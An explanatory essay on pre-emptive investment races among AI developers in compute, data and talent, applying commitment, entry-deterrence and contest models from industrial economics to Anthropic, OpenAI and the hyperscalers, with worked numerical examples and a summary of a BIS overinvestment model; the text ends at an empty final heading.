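# Pre-emptive investment races in compute, data and talent among AI developers

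## What pre-emptive investment is and why AI developers invest early

Pre-emptive investment is spending that a firm makes before a contest in order to change how its rivals will act in it. The standard example in economics is a manufacturer that builds a larger factory than its sales require. A newcomer who sees the spare capacity expects a price war and stays out. AI developers now buy computing capacity, data and skilled people on a scale that suggests they may also be trying to influence rivals, and they buy years before they know how the next round of competition will go. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, five of the largest spenders, plan up to $828 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It is hard to tell from the totals how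 much of that money is meant to influence rivals and how much simply follows demand.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described one such purchase on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Building a data centre or reserving capacity in one takes a year or two, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much computing it would have in late 2027. Its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing roughly tenfold annually. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion a year, and in principle Anthropic could have ordered computing to match. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could keep the company from bankruptcy. He chose an amount that would cover strong growth, though not two more tenfold years, and accepted the risk that customers would want more than Anthropic could serve. Anthropic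 also could not know which models its rivals would be selling by late 2027, or at what price.

Earlier guesses of this kind had turned out low. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it stated in its IPO prospectus that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. By spring 2026 its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A developer with idle chips can make such an offer at little cost, but one that is already turning customers away cannot match it, because it would have had to order the chips a year or more earlier.

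### The companies and the three inputs

Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell access to them. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, own data centres and rent out computing power. In *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, counts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the five biggest. Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD supply the processors.

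Many companies play more than one of these roles. Alphabet trains its own Gemini models, designs its own chips and rents computing power to Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Gemini. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, also rents chips to Anthropic. The builder in the factory example gains when the newcomer gives up, but Alphabet would lose a large customer if Anthropic gave up, so it has less to gain from scaring off that rival.

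These companies compete for compute (the chips, data centres and electric power used to train and run AI models), data and talent. How well an early purchase can hold off a rival depends on the input.

| Input | Lead time | Does one firm's use stop another's? | Can the buyer resell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | A year or two for new data centres | Yes | Largely, by renting it out |
| Data | Short for an existing archive, long for records that build up from a firm's own users | No, unless the licence is exclusive | Only if the licence allows it |
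| Talent | Months to hire someone, years to train a researcher | Yes | No, and the employee can leave |

Each hour of a chip's time can go to only one user, and when suppliers cannot fill every order, an early order can delay a later one. Compute is also the easiest of the three inputs to transfer to another company. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, described a deal under which Anthropic rents more than 220,000 graphics processors from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, though PitchBook estimated that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceX earns money on its chips from a company that competes with its own AI division. But if demand fell for every developer at once, the owner might not find anyone to rent its chips at a decent price.

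Data is different because copying a text archive does not use it up. A developer that licenses a newspaper's back issues early keeps them from rivals only if the contract forbids the newspaper to license them again. Any power to hold off rivals comes from that exclusivity clause and has little to do with buying early.

A researcher normally works for one employer, so a developer that hires one from a rival gains skills that the rival loses. But the developer does not own those skills, and a rival can hire the researcher away with a better offer. Talent is therefore quicker to acquire than compute or data, and harder to keep.

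### Three motives for building early

The industry measures data-centre capacity by the electric power it draws. If a developer expects its customers to need 100 megawatts in two years and orders that amount, it is building for expected demand. Rivals affect the order only by changing the forecast.

Now suppose the developer also fears a shortage, in which late buyers would have to wait or pay far more. It orders 120 megawatts, with the extra 20 as insurance. The fear is reasonable. In June 2026 the BIS reported growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced semiconductors and grid equipment, and warned that shortages may amplify over-investment as firms lock in future capacity through long contracts. Anthropic has had to buy short-term compute when demand exceeded its own supply, typically at a higher price per unit.

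Finally, suppose the developer orders 150 megawatts because it expects a rival who learns of the order to foresee cheap, plentiful service and scale back its own plans. The last 30 megawatts are pre-emptive investment in the strict sense. If the rival's plans were already final, the developer would still want the first 120 megawatts but would have no reason to buy the other 30. Monsanto made a purer pre-emptive move before its patent on the sweetener aspartame expired, when it signed contracts with Coca-Cola and Pepsi that left a new producer with far fewer buyers to win.

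A developer can also influence a rival through foreclosure, which means denying it an input it needs or making that input more expensive. Foreclosure works even if the rival never learns who bought the chips. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis warned in spring 2026, according to Axios, that Anthropic might have to take lower-quality compute because OpenAI was locking up the premium supply. If that happened, OpenAI's purchases hurt Anthropic, but OpenAI may have made them only to protect itself against a shortage. An outsider can infer almost nothing about the motive from the purchases alone and needs other evidence, such as how a firm's spending responds to a rival's announcements.

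The BIS suggested that the AI investment boom may stem partly from a belief that only a few firms with superior technology will end up dominating the market. *The AI investment race*, by BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), models a winner-take-most race in which firms commit more capital than the social returns justify. A firm in such a race spends more because its rivals do, but it may only want to finish ahead of them, not to change what they do. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more than $300 billion a year. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded some gain, then went back to the danger of going bankrupt first. Neither of them suggested that Anthropic might buy more to make the competitor buy less.

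Capacity that a developer orders only to serve customers can still change later competition. Amodei gave a simplified example in which a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train its next model, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers want less than the developer forecast, the spare chips go to research. Profit falls, but the next model is stronger, so rivals face a better product.

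### Contests, sunk costs and commitments

The motives are easier to follow in a smaller case, such as two pizzerias competing for customers on a new housing estate. They are in a contest, a competition in which each side pays its own costs and the result depends on everyone's effort. Both pay for leaflets, and neither can recover the printing costs. The number of customers each wins depends on both pizzerias' leaflets.

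One pizzeria then builds a brick oven into its wall. The oven costs $20,000, or $2 a pizza over the 10,000 pizzas the owner expects to bake. Ingredients, gas and labour add $6, so the owner needs to expect a price of at least $8 to justify building it. Once the oven is built, the $20,000 is a sunk cost, meaning money the owner cannot recover, and selling at any price above $6 is better than not baking. (The price of a delivery van would not be sunk in the same way, because the owner could sell the van.) Cutting the price to $7 to attract the other pizzeria's regulars now makes sense, though the owner would not have built the oven to sell pizzas at that price. The cut is an example of an aggressive strategy, a later choice that benefits a firm and harms its rival. Aggressive strategies available to AI developers include lower prices, looser usage limits, earlier releases and less testing before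 a release.

The oven affects the rival's plans only if the rival knows about it and expects it to stay. A commitment is a step that is hard to undo and visible to rivals, so they must take it as given. A ten-year lease with no way out is a commitment if the neighbours know its terms, but a banner promising the lowest prices in town is not, because the owner can take it down the next morning. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the term "strategic move" for such steps in 1960, pointed out that they work by restricting the mover's own choices, as the lease does by making it hard for the owner to leave.

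Two of Anthropic's contracts have similar headline values but differ in how firmly they commit the company. Its contract with Google is take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion for computing between April 2026 and July 2033, and can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. The SpaceX deal, which has grown since PitchBook described it, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but Tom's Hardware reported that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. The Google contract is therefore much better evidence for a rival estimating how much capacity Anthropic is sure to have in 2030.

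A promise to pay also commits a company only as far as it can pay. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would perform through changes in technology, competition or regulation. Broadcom and Google, which have longer records and more varied income, help to make up for that lack of evidence.

Anthropic's customers, meanwhile, have promised much less in return. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a minimum spend, by offering lower rates. It must pay for its computing capacity whether or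 not customers use it, so a discount that fills the capacity can be worth giving. The contracts also keep customers out of rivals' reach for years.

### Two separate questions

Whether investing early makes aggressive competition more profitable later is a separate question from whether firms invest early for that reason. The owner of the pizzeria may have built the oven only because the housing estate was coming, and still find afterwards that selling cheap pizza is profitable. Or the owner may have built an enormous oven to frighten a competitor who never noticed it.

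Public statements are better evidence of how AI developers view their computing capacity than of why they ordered it. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced a more powerful model named Mythos, OpenAI told investors that its early push for computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, and forecast 30 gigawatts for itself by 2030, Quartz (2026) reported. By then OpenAI clearly regarded the capacity as useful against a rival, but that doesn't show why it had ordered it. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics had called OpenAI's building programme too costly, so OpenAI had good reason to present the capacity as a competitive advantage, whatever its original motive.

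## How an investment made first changes a rival's best response

OpenAI told investors in 2026 that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic would have reason to retreat only if it expected OpenAI to use that capacity aggressively. Economists took about 25 years to work out when that expectation is reasonable.

### From a bet to a factory

Thomas Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is his limit won't persuade a seller who knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller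 can see the bet and must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The trick can fail if the seller pays the third party a small sum to release the buyer, since the parties to a contract can agree to undo it. Bets with many different people would be harder to unwind. The trick can also fail if buyer and seller each send a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. They are then committed to incompatible prices, and there is no sale.

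Michael Spence's *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) applied the idea to factories, which are hard to undo whatever anyone later agrees. An established firm can build so much capacity that a newcomer would lose money if the firm ran all of it. Some of that capacity may stand idle unless someone enters. The firm's costs are then higher than its output requires, and customers pay more than in older theories, where the firm deters entry by always charging a low price.

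Once a newcomer had arrived, however, the firm would have little reason to run its idle capacity, because flooding the market would hurt the firm too and could no longer prevent the entry. Avinash Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979), published as a journal article in 1980, dealt with this problem. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business (AUEB), Dixit showed that Spence's idle capacity came from an equilibrium that was not subgame-perfect, meaning that it relied on a threat the firm would not carry out. In Dixit's account, capacity still matters because, like the pizzeria's oven, it makes another unit cheap enough to be worth selling.

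### Building 30 units first

Two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 − q1 − q2 dollars, where q1 and q2 are the quantities they sell. Each unit costs $10 to produce and needs $30 of capacity.

With no head start, a unit costs either firm $40, so firm 1 earns (60 − q1 − q2) × q1. Its best response, the output that earns it the most given firm 2's output, is (60 − q2) / 2. Firm 2's is (60 − q1) / 2. Both firms are at their best response only when each sells 20 units. The price is then $60, and each firm earns $20 on each of its 20 units, or $400.

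If firm 1 builds 30 units of capacity before firm 2 decides, firm 2's best response is to build 15. The price falls to $55, firm 1 earns $450 and firm 2 earns $225.

Firm 2 would have ignored a mere announcement that firm 1 would produce 30 units, because if firm 1 had not yet built anything, its best response to firm 2's 15 units would be only 22.5. Once firm 1 has built capacity for 30 units, its best response is to use all of it. At outputs of 30 and 15, firm 1's last unit sells for $55 but lowers the price of all 30 of its units by $1, so it adds $25 to revenue. That is less than the $40 it costs to build and run a new unit, but more than the $10 it costs to run one already built. Firm 1 therefore uses all its capacity and has no reason to build more.

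The gain comes entirely from being first. If both firms build at the same time, neither can respond to the other, so each builds 20 units and earns $400. The result is worse if, as with Schelling's crossed letters, each believes it is first and builds 30. The price then drops to $40 and neither earns anything. Once the factories are built, running 30 units is still each firm's best response to the other's 30, so neither will cut output.

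### Keeping a rival out

Suppose that entering the market also costs firm 2 a fixed $150. If firm 1 builds 30 units of capacity, firm 2 will still enter, because it would earn $225 and keep $75 after paying to enter. In this example, firm 2's earnings before the entry cost equal the square of its output, so to keep it out, firm 1 has to reduce firm 2's best output to the square root of 150, about 12.25. That takes about 35.5 units of capacity. Firm 1 then sells 35.5 units at $64.50 and earns about $870. With no threat of entry, it would earn $900 by selling 30 units at $70. The extra capacity therefore costs it about $30 of profit, but it would earn only $450 if it shared the market.

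Firm 1's best policy depends on firm 2's entry cost. Glenn Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Strategic Investment* (2022), use three categories from the economist Joe Bain. Entry is blockaded if firm 2 would stay out even when firm 1 ignores the threat, which in the example is true for entry costs above $225. Between $100 and $225, firm 1 can deter entry by building more than it otherwise would. Below $100, it has to accommodate firm 2, which means letting it in and investing with the later competition in mind. The limit is $100 because firm 1 would willingly run at most 40 units against firm 2, and firm 2 can still earn $100 against 40.

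Spence's and Dixit's models also differ over this ceiling. With an entry cost of only $25, a firm following Spence would build 50 units, run 45 of them while alone, and rely on the threat of running all 50 to keep firm 2 out. If that worked, its profit would be $525, more than it would earn by sharing the market. But if firm 2 entered anyway, firm 1 would run only 40 units and firm 2 would clear $75, so the last ten units do not deter entry.

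An investment does not deter a rival that cannot see it. *Strategic Pre-Commitment* (Munoz-Garcia, 2017) gives an example in which an established firm earns $1,000 alone and $400 if a newcomer enters, while the newcomer earns $50. The firm can spend $500 on cheaper production, which makes low prices its best response to entry. The newcomer would then lose $25 by entering, so it stays out, and the firm keeps $700. If the newcomer must decide without knowing whether the firm has invested, the firm is better off not investing, whatever the newcomer does. The newcomer can work this out, so it enters.

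### The four cases

Firm 1 gains from looking aggressive because firm 2 responds by cutting back, but some rivals fight instead. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) introduced terms for these two cases in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. Choices are strategic substitutes if a rival responds to aggression by backing off, and strategic complements if it responds in kind. Quantities are usually substitutes and prices are usually complements, though Ellison points out that this doesn't hold for some demand curves.

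Ellison calls an investment tough if it lowers the rival's eventual profit and soft if it raises that profit. A cheaper production process is tough. Advertising that increases demand for the whole industry's product is soft. So is a promise to refund past customers if the price later falls, because it gives the firm a reason not to cut its price.

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, put the two distinctions together. Their advice for a firm whose rival is staying in the market is:

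| | Tough investment | Soft investment |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic substitutes** | Top dog: invest more | Lean and hungry: invest less |
| **Strategic complements** | Puppy dog: invest less | Fat cat: invest more |

"More" and "less" here are relative to what the firm would spend if its rival could not see the investment. A teaching note, *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, applies the names to Philips's 1982 decision about whether to build a CD-pressing plant in the United States, when it was worried about Sony. As a top dog, Philips would build a big plant to keep Sony out. As a puppy dog, it would build nothing, to avoid provoking Sony into building. As a fat cat, it would build a small plant that did not threaten Sony. With a lean and hungry look, it would stay out and put the money into its other audio products.

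The rule behind the table follows from asking how a little more investment changes firm 1's profit. Write k for the investment, a1 and a2 for the two firms' later choices (prices or quantities), and π1 and π2 for their profits. Then

dπ1/dk = ∂π1/∂k + (∂π1/∂a2) × (da2/dk)

The first term is the direct effect, what the investment would earn if firm 2 did not change its behaviour. The second is the strategic effect, the change in firm 2's behaviour multiplied by what that change is worth to firm 1. Firm 1's own later choice has no term because firm 1 already sets it at the most profitable level, where a small shift makes no difference to profit.

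In the capacity example, both firms start at 20 units and firm 1 builds a 21st. If firm 2 kept selling 20, firm 1's profit would fall from $400 to $399, so the direct effect is −$1. But firm 2 cuts its output to 19.5, which raises the price by 50 cents on all 21 units. This strategic effect adds $10.50 to firm 1's profit and is the only reason the extra unit is worth building.

Whether the strategic effect helps or hurts depends on how firm 2 responds. If the investment reaches firm 2 only through firm 1's later behaviour, da2/dk equals the slope of firm 2's best response multiplied by da1/dk. Assume also that each firm's choice affects the other in the same way, as when each would like the other to charge more. Then ∂π1/∂a2 has the same sign as ∂π2/∂a1, and

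sign of strategic effect = sign of firm 2's slope × sign of (∂π2/∂a1 × da1/dk)

The last bracket is the effect of firm 1's changed behaviour on firm 2's profit, which is negative for a tough investment and positive for a soft one. The slope of firm 2's best response is negative for strategic substitutes and positive for strategic complements. In the top dog case both terms are negative, so the strategic effect is positive and firm 1 should invest more. The other three boxes follow in the same way.

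### When a cost cut backfires

Now suppose the firms choose prices and sell similar but not identical products. Firm 1 sells 90 − 2p1 + p2 units, where p1 and p2 are the firms' prices, and firm 2's demand is the same with the prices swapped. Each unit costs $30. Both firms charge $50, sell 40 units and earn $800.

A new process would cut firm 1's unit cost by $15, to $15. If firm 2 never finds out and keeps its price at $50, firm 1 lowers its price to $42.50 and earns $1,512.50 before paying for the process. If firm 2 does find out, it expects the price cut and lowers its own price to $48, so firm 1 charges $42 and earns $1,458. In the earlier market, where firms chose quantities, firm 1 earns more if firm 2 knows about the cost cut. When its unit cost there falls by the same $15, from $40 to $25, firm 1 earns about $756 if firm 2 doesn't find out and $900 if it does, because firm 2 then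 sells only 15 units.

| Firm 1's gain from a $15 cost cut | Firm 2 does not notice | Firm 2 notices and responds |
|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities | $356 | $500 |
| Firms choose prices | $713 | $658 |

If the process costs $400, the quantity-setting firm should buy it only if its rival will notice. If it costs $680, the price-setting firm gains only if its rival will not notice, because otherwise it ends up with $778, less than the $800 it started with. In the lecture accompanying the slides, Ellison (2022) uses the same reasoning to explain why a firm might refuse a technology that would clearly pay for itself. Bulow and colleagues likewise found that firms whose choices are strategic complements underinvest in fixed costs, whereas earlier studies had emphasised excess capacity.

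The puppy dog's restraint makes sense only towards a rival that will stay in the market. A price-setting firm that wants to keep a newcomer out should still be tough, because deterrence depends only on making the newcomer's profit too small to cover its entry cost. Federico Etro's *Aggressive leaders* (2006) extends this to markets that new firms keep entering for as long as they can make money. If the leader holds back to keep prices high, more firms enter. So the leader does best by choosing whatever level of investment makes it aggressive, whether firms compete on price or quantity, which leaves only the top dog and the lean and hungry look as its best strategies. Etro's formula for the simplest version, applied to the capacity example with its $150 entry cost, gives the same 35.5 units.

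The right investment policy for an AI developer therefore depends partly on which rivals it is most worried about. Visibly cutting its costs may lower the prices it can charge when competing with an established company such as Google, but the same investment could help if its main concern is a stream of start-ups.

### Investments that hit the rival directly

Thomas von Ungern-Sternberg (1999), in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*, objected that the rule rests on a very restrictive assumption, that the investment has no direct effect on the rival's best response. A cheaper production process meets this condition, because firm 1's costs affect firm 2 only through firm 1's price. Advertising and research often don't, since they can take customers from firm 2 even when neither firm changes its price. Von Ungern-Sternberg showed that the clear division between substitutes and complements no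 longer holds once the investment shifts firm 2's best response directly.

Foreclosure gives a simple example. Suppose the price-setting firms both charge $50, and firm 1 then buys so much of a scarce input that firm 2's cost rises from $30 to $45. Firm 2 now charges $58 and firm 1 charges $52. The purchase is tough, because firm 2's profit falls from $800 to $338, and prices are strategic complements. Under the table's rule, firm 1 should hold back, as the puppy dog does. Yet its profit rises to $968 before the cost of the purchase, because firm 2 has raised its price. *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, a 1988 working paper by Charles Holt and David Scheffman for the US Federal Trade Commission, lists this kind of "overbuying" among the ways a dominant firm can disadvantage smaller competitors.

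A better product also makes competition harder for rivals directly, even if its price barely changes. In *Restricting Entry without Aggressive Pricing*, Martín Alfaro and David Lander (2021), who had phones such as Apple's and Samsung's in mind, found that a leading firm can keep entrants out by improving its product and charging more for it. Models in which firms can invest only in cutting costs leave out this strategy, because a firm in them can compete aggressively only by lowering its price.

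Both kinds of direct effect are plausible in AI. A stronger model can win customers from a competitor at the same price, and a large chip order during a shortage may raise the price the competitor pays for chips. The four boxes are therefore less reliable for AI developers than for the manufacturers in the textbook examples. The split into direct and strategic effects still holds, but one has to work out the rival's response separately for each investment.

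### What must hold for AI developers

For the capacity argument to apply, rivals have to see the investment while they can still change their own plans. Press releases and share-sale documents show some of the large contracts, but they show less clearly whether the chips will serve customers or train the next model, which a competitor needs to know when deciding how much capacity to order. Timing matters just as much. If several developers place orders in the same few months for delivery two years later, none of them moves first as firm 1 does. They are closer to the firms that build simultaneously or, if each thinks it is ahead, to the pair that build 30 units each and earn nothing.

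The investment also has to be hard to reverse. A company can't undo the construction of a data centre, but Schelling's objection applies to a contract for one, because the parties can agree to change it. Anthropic's take-or-pay agreement with Google binds Anthropic only as long as Google enforces the terms. A competitor should take the agreement less seriously as a commitment than a building of the same value, but more seriously than Anthropic's cancellable deal with SpaceX.

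Resale is harder to deal with. Suppose a company in another industry would pay firm 1 a rent of $20 for each unit of capacity it leaves free. Using a unit then costs firm 1 $30, which is the $10 running cost plus the $20 rent it gives up, and the most it would willingly run against firm 2 drops from 40 units to about 27. At a rent of $30, that maximum drops to 20 units, and firm 1 gains nothing by building first. In the version with the $150 entry cost, a rent of $7 is enough for firm 2 to enter.

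A developer that overestimates demand can rent out its spare chips. This option also makes its capacity less of a threat, because using chips to undercut a competitor means giving up the rent they could earn. In a glut, however, rents collapse, and the developer's best remaining option may be to sell its services at any price above the cost of running the chips. A competitor deciding whether to back off therefore has to guess both how much capacity will arrive and what chips will rent for when it does.

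The effect of an early investment also depends on whether developers' choices are substitutes or complements, which may vary with the state of the market. While capacity is short, each developer can serve only as many customers as its earlier orders allow, which is close to choosing quantities. OpenAI's offer to double its usage limits when Anthropic capped its own fits substitutes, since one company expanded as the other cut back. If chips were plentiful, developers could compete mainly on price, and a visible investment in cheaper service might then only lower prices for everyone. Observed prices and release dates are better evidence on this than a single exchange over usage limits. The four cases also describe firms that share a market, and a race for a single prize works differently.

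## Spending to win a prize: how races produce too much investment

Suppose two AI developers are competing for a bank contract worth $100 million to the winner. Each can improve its chances by paying for more training runs, but the loser doesn't get its money back. In the economist Gordon Tullock's model of such a contest, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a developer that pays for 30 of the 40 runs has a 75% chance.

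If a run costs $1 million, firm 1's expected profit in millions of dollars is

100 × x1 / (x1 + x2) − x1

where x1 and x2 are the numbers of runs. One more run raises firm 1's chance of winning by about x2 / (x1 + x2)², so firm 1 keeps adding runs until 100 times that amount has fallen to the $1 million a run costs. Two equal firms reach this point at 25 runs each. They have even odds, and each expects $50 million minus the $25 million it spent.

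Both firms would do better with ten runs each, because the odds would still be even and each could expect a profit of $40 million. But if one firm buys only ten, the other earns most by buying about 22, which raises its expected profit to nearly $47 million. The first firm then has the same reason to buy more.

Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for the loss of a prize's value through the contestants' combined spending. Two equal firms spend a total of $50 million, which is half the prize. Four equal firms buy 18.75 runs each, spend a total of $75 million, and each expect a net gain of only $6.25 million. With n equal firms, the share of the prize lost is (n − 1) / n.

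### When the highest effort wins outright

In a Tullock contest, a firm that spends slightly less than its rival still has nearly even odds. In an all-pay auction, the firm that spends the most always wins, and every firm still pays. If firm 2 predictably spent $40 million, firm 1 would spend a little more and take the contract, so each firm has to keep its spending unpredictable. When the firms are equal, each picks an amount at random between nothing and $100 million. Together they spend $100 million on average, which is the full value of the prize, so neither expects any profit. In half of these races their combined spending exceeds $100 million, even though neither firm has made a mistake.

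Many contests fall between the two models. A more general version of Tullock's formula raises each firm's effort to a power r before working out the shares. The larger r is, the more a small lead matters. A firm with 10% more effort than its rival has a 52% chance of winning when r is 1 and a 55% chance when r is 2. For values of r up to 2, two equal firms together spend r/2 of the prize's value, which is a quarter of it when r is 0.5 and all of it when r is 2.

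The same result holds without a single winner. If the bank split its contract between the developers in proportion to their training runs, each would face the same calculation and still buy 25 runs. Each developer's spending depends on how much revenue one more dollar takes from the other.

### Investing before the contest

The model can also include an earlier stage in which either firm can pay to halve the cost of a training run, perhaps by designing its own chips. Alphabet did something like this. According to *The Warring States Period*, an essay on LessWrong, the company's decade of investment in TPUs, its own AI chips, gave it a significant advantage in compute.

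If only firm 1 invests, its effort rises from 25 runs to 44.4, while firm 2's falls to 22.2. Firm 1 now has two chances in three of winning, and its 44.4 cheaper runs cost it only $22.2 million. The expected profits, before subtracting the cost of the investment, are:

| Firm 1's profit, firm 2's profit ($ million) | Firm 2 does not invest | Firm 2 invests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 does not invest** | 25, 25 | 11.1, 44.4 |
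| **Firm 1 invests** | 44.4, 11.1 | 25, 25 |

If both invest, they have even odds again. Each buys 50 runs at half price, spending the same $25 million on effort as before.

Suppose the investment costs $10 million. A firm whose rival has not invested can raise its profit from $25 million to $34.4 million by investing, and a firm whose rival has invested can raise its profit from $11.1 million to $15 million. Both therefore invest, and each earns $15 million instead of $25 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

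At a cost of $16 million, investing still pays for a firm whose rival has not invested, since it ends up with $28.4 million. If the rival has already invested, investing too would leave the firm with $9 million, less than the $11.1 million it can expect without investing. Only one firm can profitably invest, so whichever commits first gains. If both commit at once, each believing it is first, both end up with $9 million. There is room for only one firm to invest profitably at any cost between about $13.9 million and $19.4 million. Below that range both firms invest, and above it neither does.

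Most of the investor's gain does not depend on influencing the rival. If firm 2 never learned of the investment and stayed at 25 runs, firm 1 would buy about 46 runs and expect $41.8 million. So roughly $17 million of its $19 million gain comes from cheaper runs, and less than $3 million comes from firm 2's retreat. A race can therefore produce a lot of spending with little pre-emption. An investment costing $18 million, however, would be pre-emptive in the strict sense, because it would pay only if firm 2 knew about it.

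The four-case taxonomy does not quite fit this contest, because firm 2's response changes direction. As firm 1 goes from zero to 25 runs, firm 2 orders more runs. Beyond 25 it orders fewer, and at 100 it orders none. Avinash Dixit studied the consequences in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987). He found that neither of two evenly matched contestants gains by committing its effort first, but a favourite gains by committing to more effort than it would otherwise choose. In the example, a firm that has halved its costs and can also order its training runs first would order 100. Its rival would then stay out, and the firm would make $50 million before paying for the investment that halved its costs.

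Johannes Münster's *Contests with Investment* (2007) put an investment stage before an all-pay auction, where the first investor's advantage is much larger than in a Tullock contest. With the same $100 million prize, if only one firm has halved its costs, it expects a profit of $50 million and its rival expects nothing. If the rival then halves its costs too, the firms are equal again and neither expects any profit, even before paying for the investment, so the rival has no reason to follow. If the investment costs $10 million, both firms invest before a Tullock contest, but only the first to commit invests before an all-pay auction.

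### The BIS model of the AI boom

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026. In the model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions. Investment by the whole industry drives technical progress, but only a handful of firms collect the rewards, as The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* explains. Each firm counts the revenue it expects to take from the others as a gain, though taking it does not raise the industry's total revenue.

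Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so about a third of their investment is excess. Where demand responds less to lower prices, they invest about three times the efficient amount.

An example with different equations shows how demand affects overinvestment. Suppose two equal developers share a market's revenue in proportion to what they have invested, and total revenue in billions of dollars is 20 times the square root of their combined investment. Doubling the investment then raises revenue by about 41%. If the two acted as one company, they would invest $100 billion, earn $200 billion in revenue and make $100 billion in profit. If they compete, together they invest $225 billion, earn $300 billion and make $75 billion. If doubling the investment raised revenue by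 only 19%, they would invest 3.4 times the joint optimum instead of 2.25 times. Total revenue would then grow little with extra investment, so most of what a developer earned from investing more would come out of its rival's revenue.

Firms racing for a head start have to raise money before revenue arrives, and Rungcharoenkitkul models them doing so with debt and circular financing. In a circular deal, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI developer, which promises to buy its chips or computing power. Firms willing to use this financing can move sooner, so in this model competition favours them and the industry becomes larger and more fragile. In *Building AI on credit*, Eren (2026) reported that a rising share of AI capital expenditure relies on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

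Larger booms also end in deeper busts, for several reasons. The more capacity the industry builds, the more productive AI has to be to pay for it. The same small example shows the effect:

| Combined investment ($ billion) | Revenue | Left over | Left over if revenue is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 | −75 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | −200 |

The developers that invested $100 billion can survive a halving of revenue without a loss. Those that raced to $225 billion cannot.

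The hardware is also specialised, so a company that has to sell its AI chips in a bust will mostly find buyers who are in the same trouble. Prices collapse, and the losses grow with debt. One firm's failure can then spread to others through their financial links, especially if a few companies sit at the centre of the network.

After the telecoms bust of 2001, new companies bought long-lived assets at fire-sale prices. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that AI chips lose their usefulness too quickly for this to happen again. If they are right, over-building in AI would leave less for later entrants than over-building in telecoms did.

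The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* used the same model to compare two scenarios for cumulative AI investment of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion over 2025–30. In the first, AI delivers all the expected revenue. In the second, its productivity falls by 50% and some of the financing unwinds. The industry's surplus shrinks as investment rises, and it could turn negative in the second scenario. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has projected $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030, which is within that investment range. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs expect AI-related spending to approach $6 trillion by then, according to The Business Times, though their figure may cover more than the BIS's.

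*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) suggests that independent AI labs would be more vulnerable to a bust than large conglomerates, which could rely on their other businesses, though with much thinner margins. The BIS also points to engineering and construction contractors, whose finances are weak compared with those of the hyperscalers they build for. Some hyperscalers lease data centres from outside owners on long contracts with exit clauses. These leases move part of the risk of a bust to the owners and make a hyperscaler's announced capacity a weaker commitment than a building it owns.

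The working paper leaves open whether the boom will end badly. Rungcharoenkitkul wrote that the potential demand for AI services is "clearly vast" and could justify a substantial expansion. But AI investment, measured against the low point before each boom, is on course to outgrow the canal, railway and dotcom booms after only three years. The boom can last only if the technology proves very productive.

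### What counts as too much

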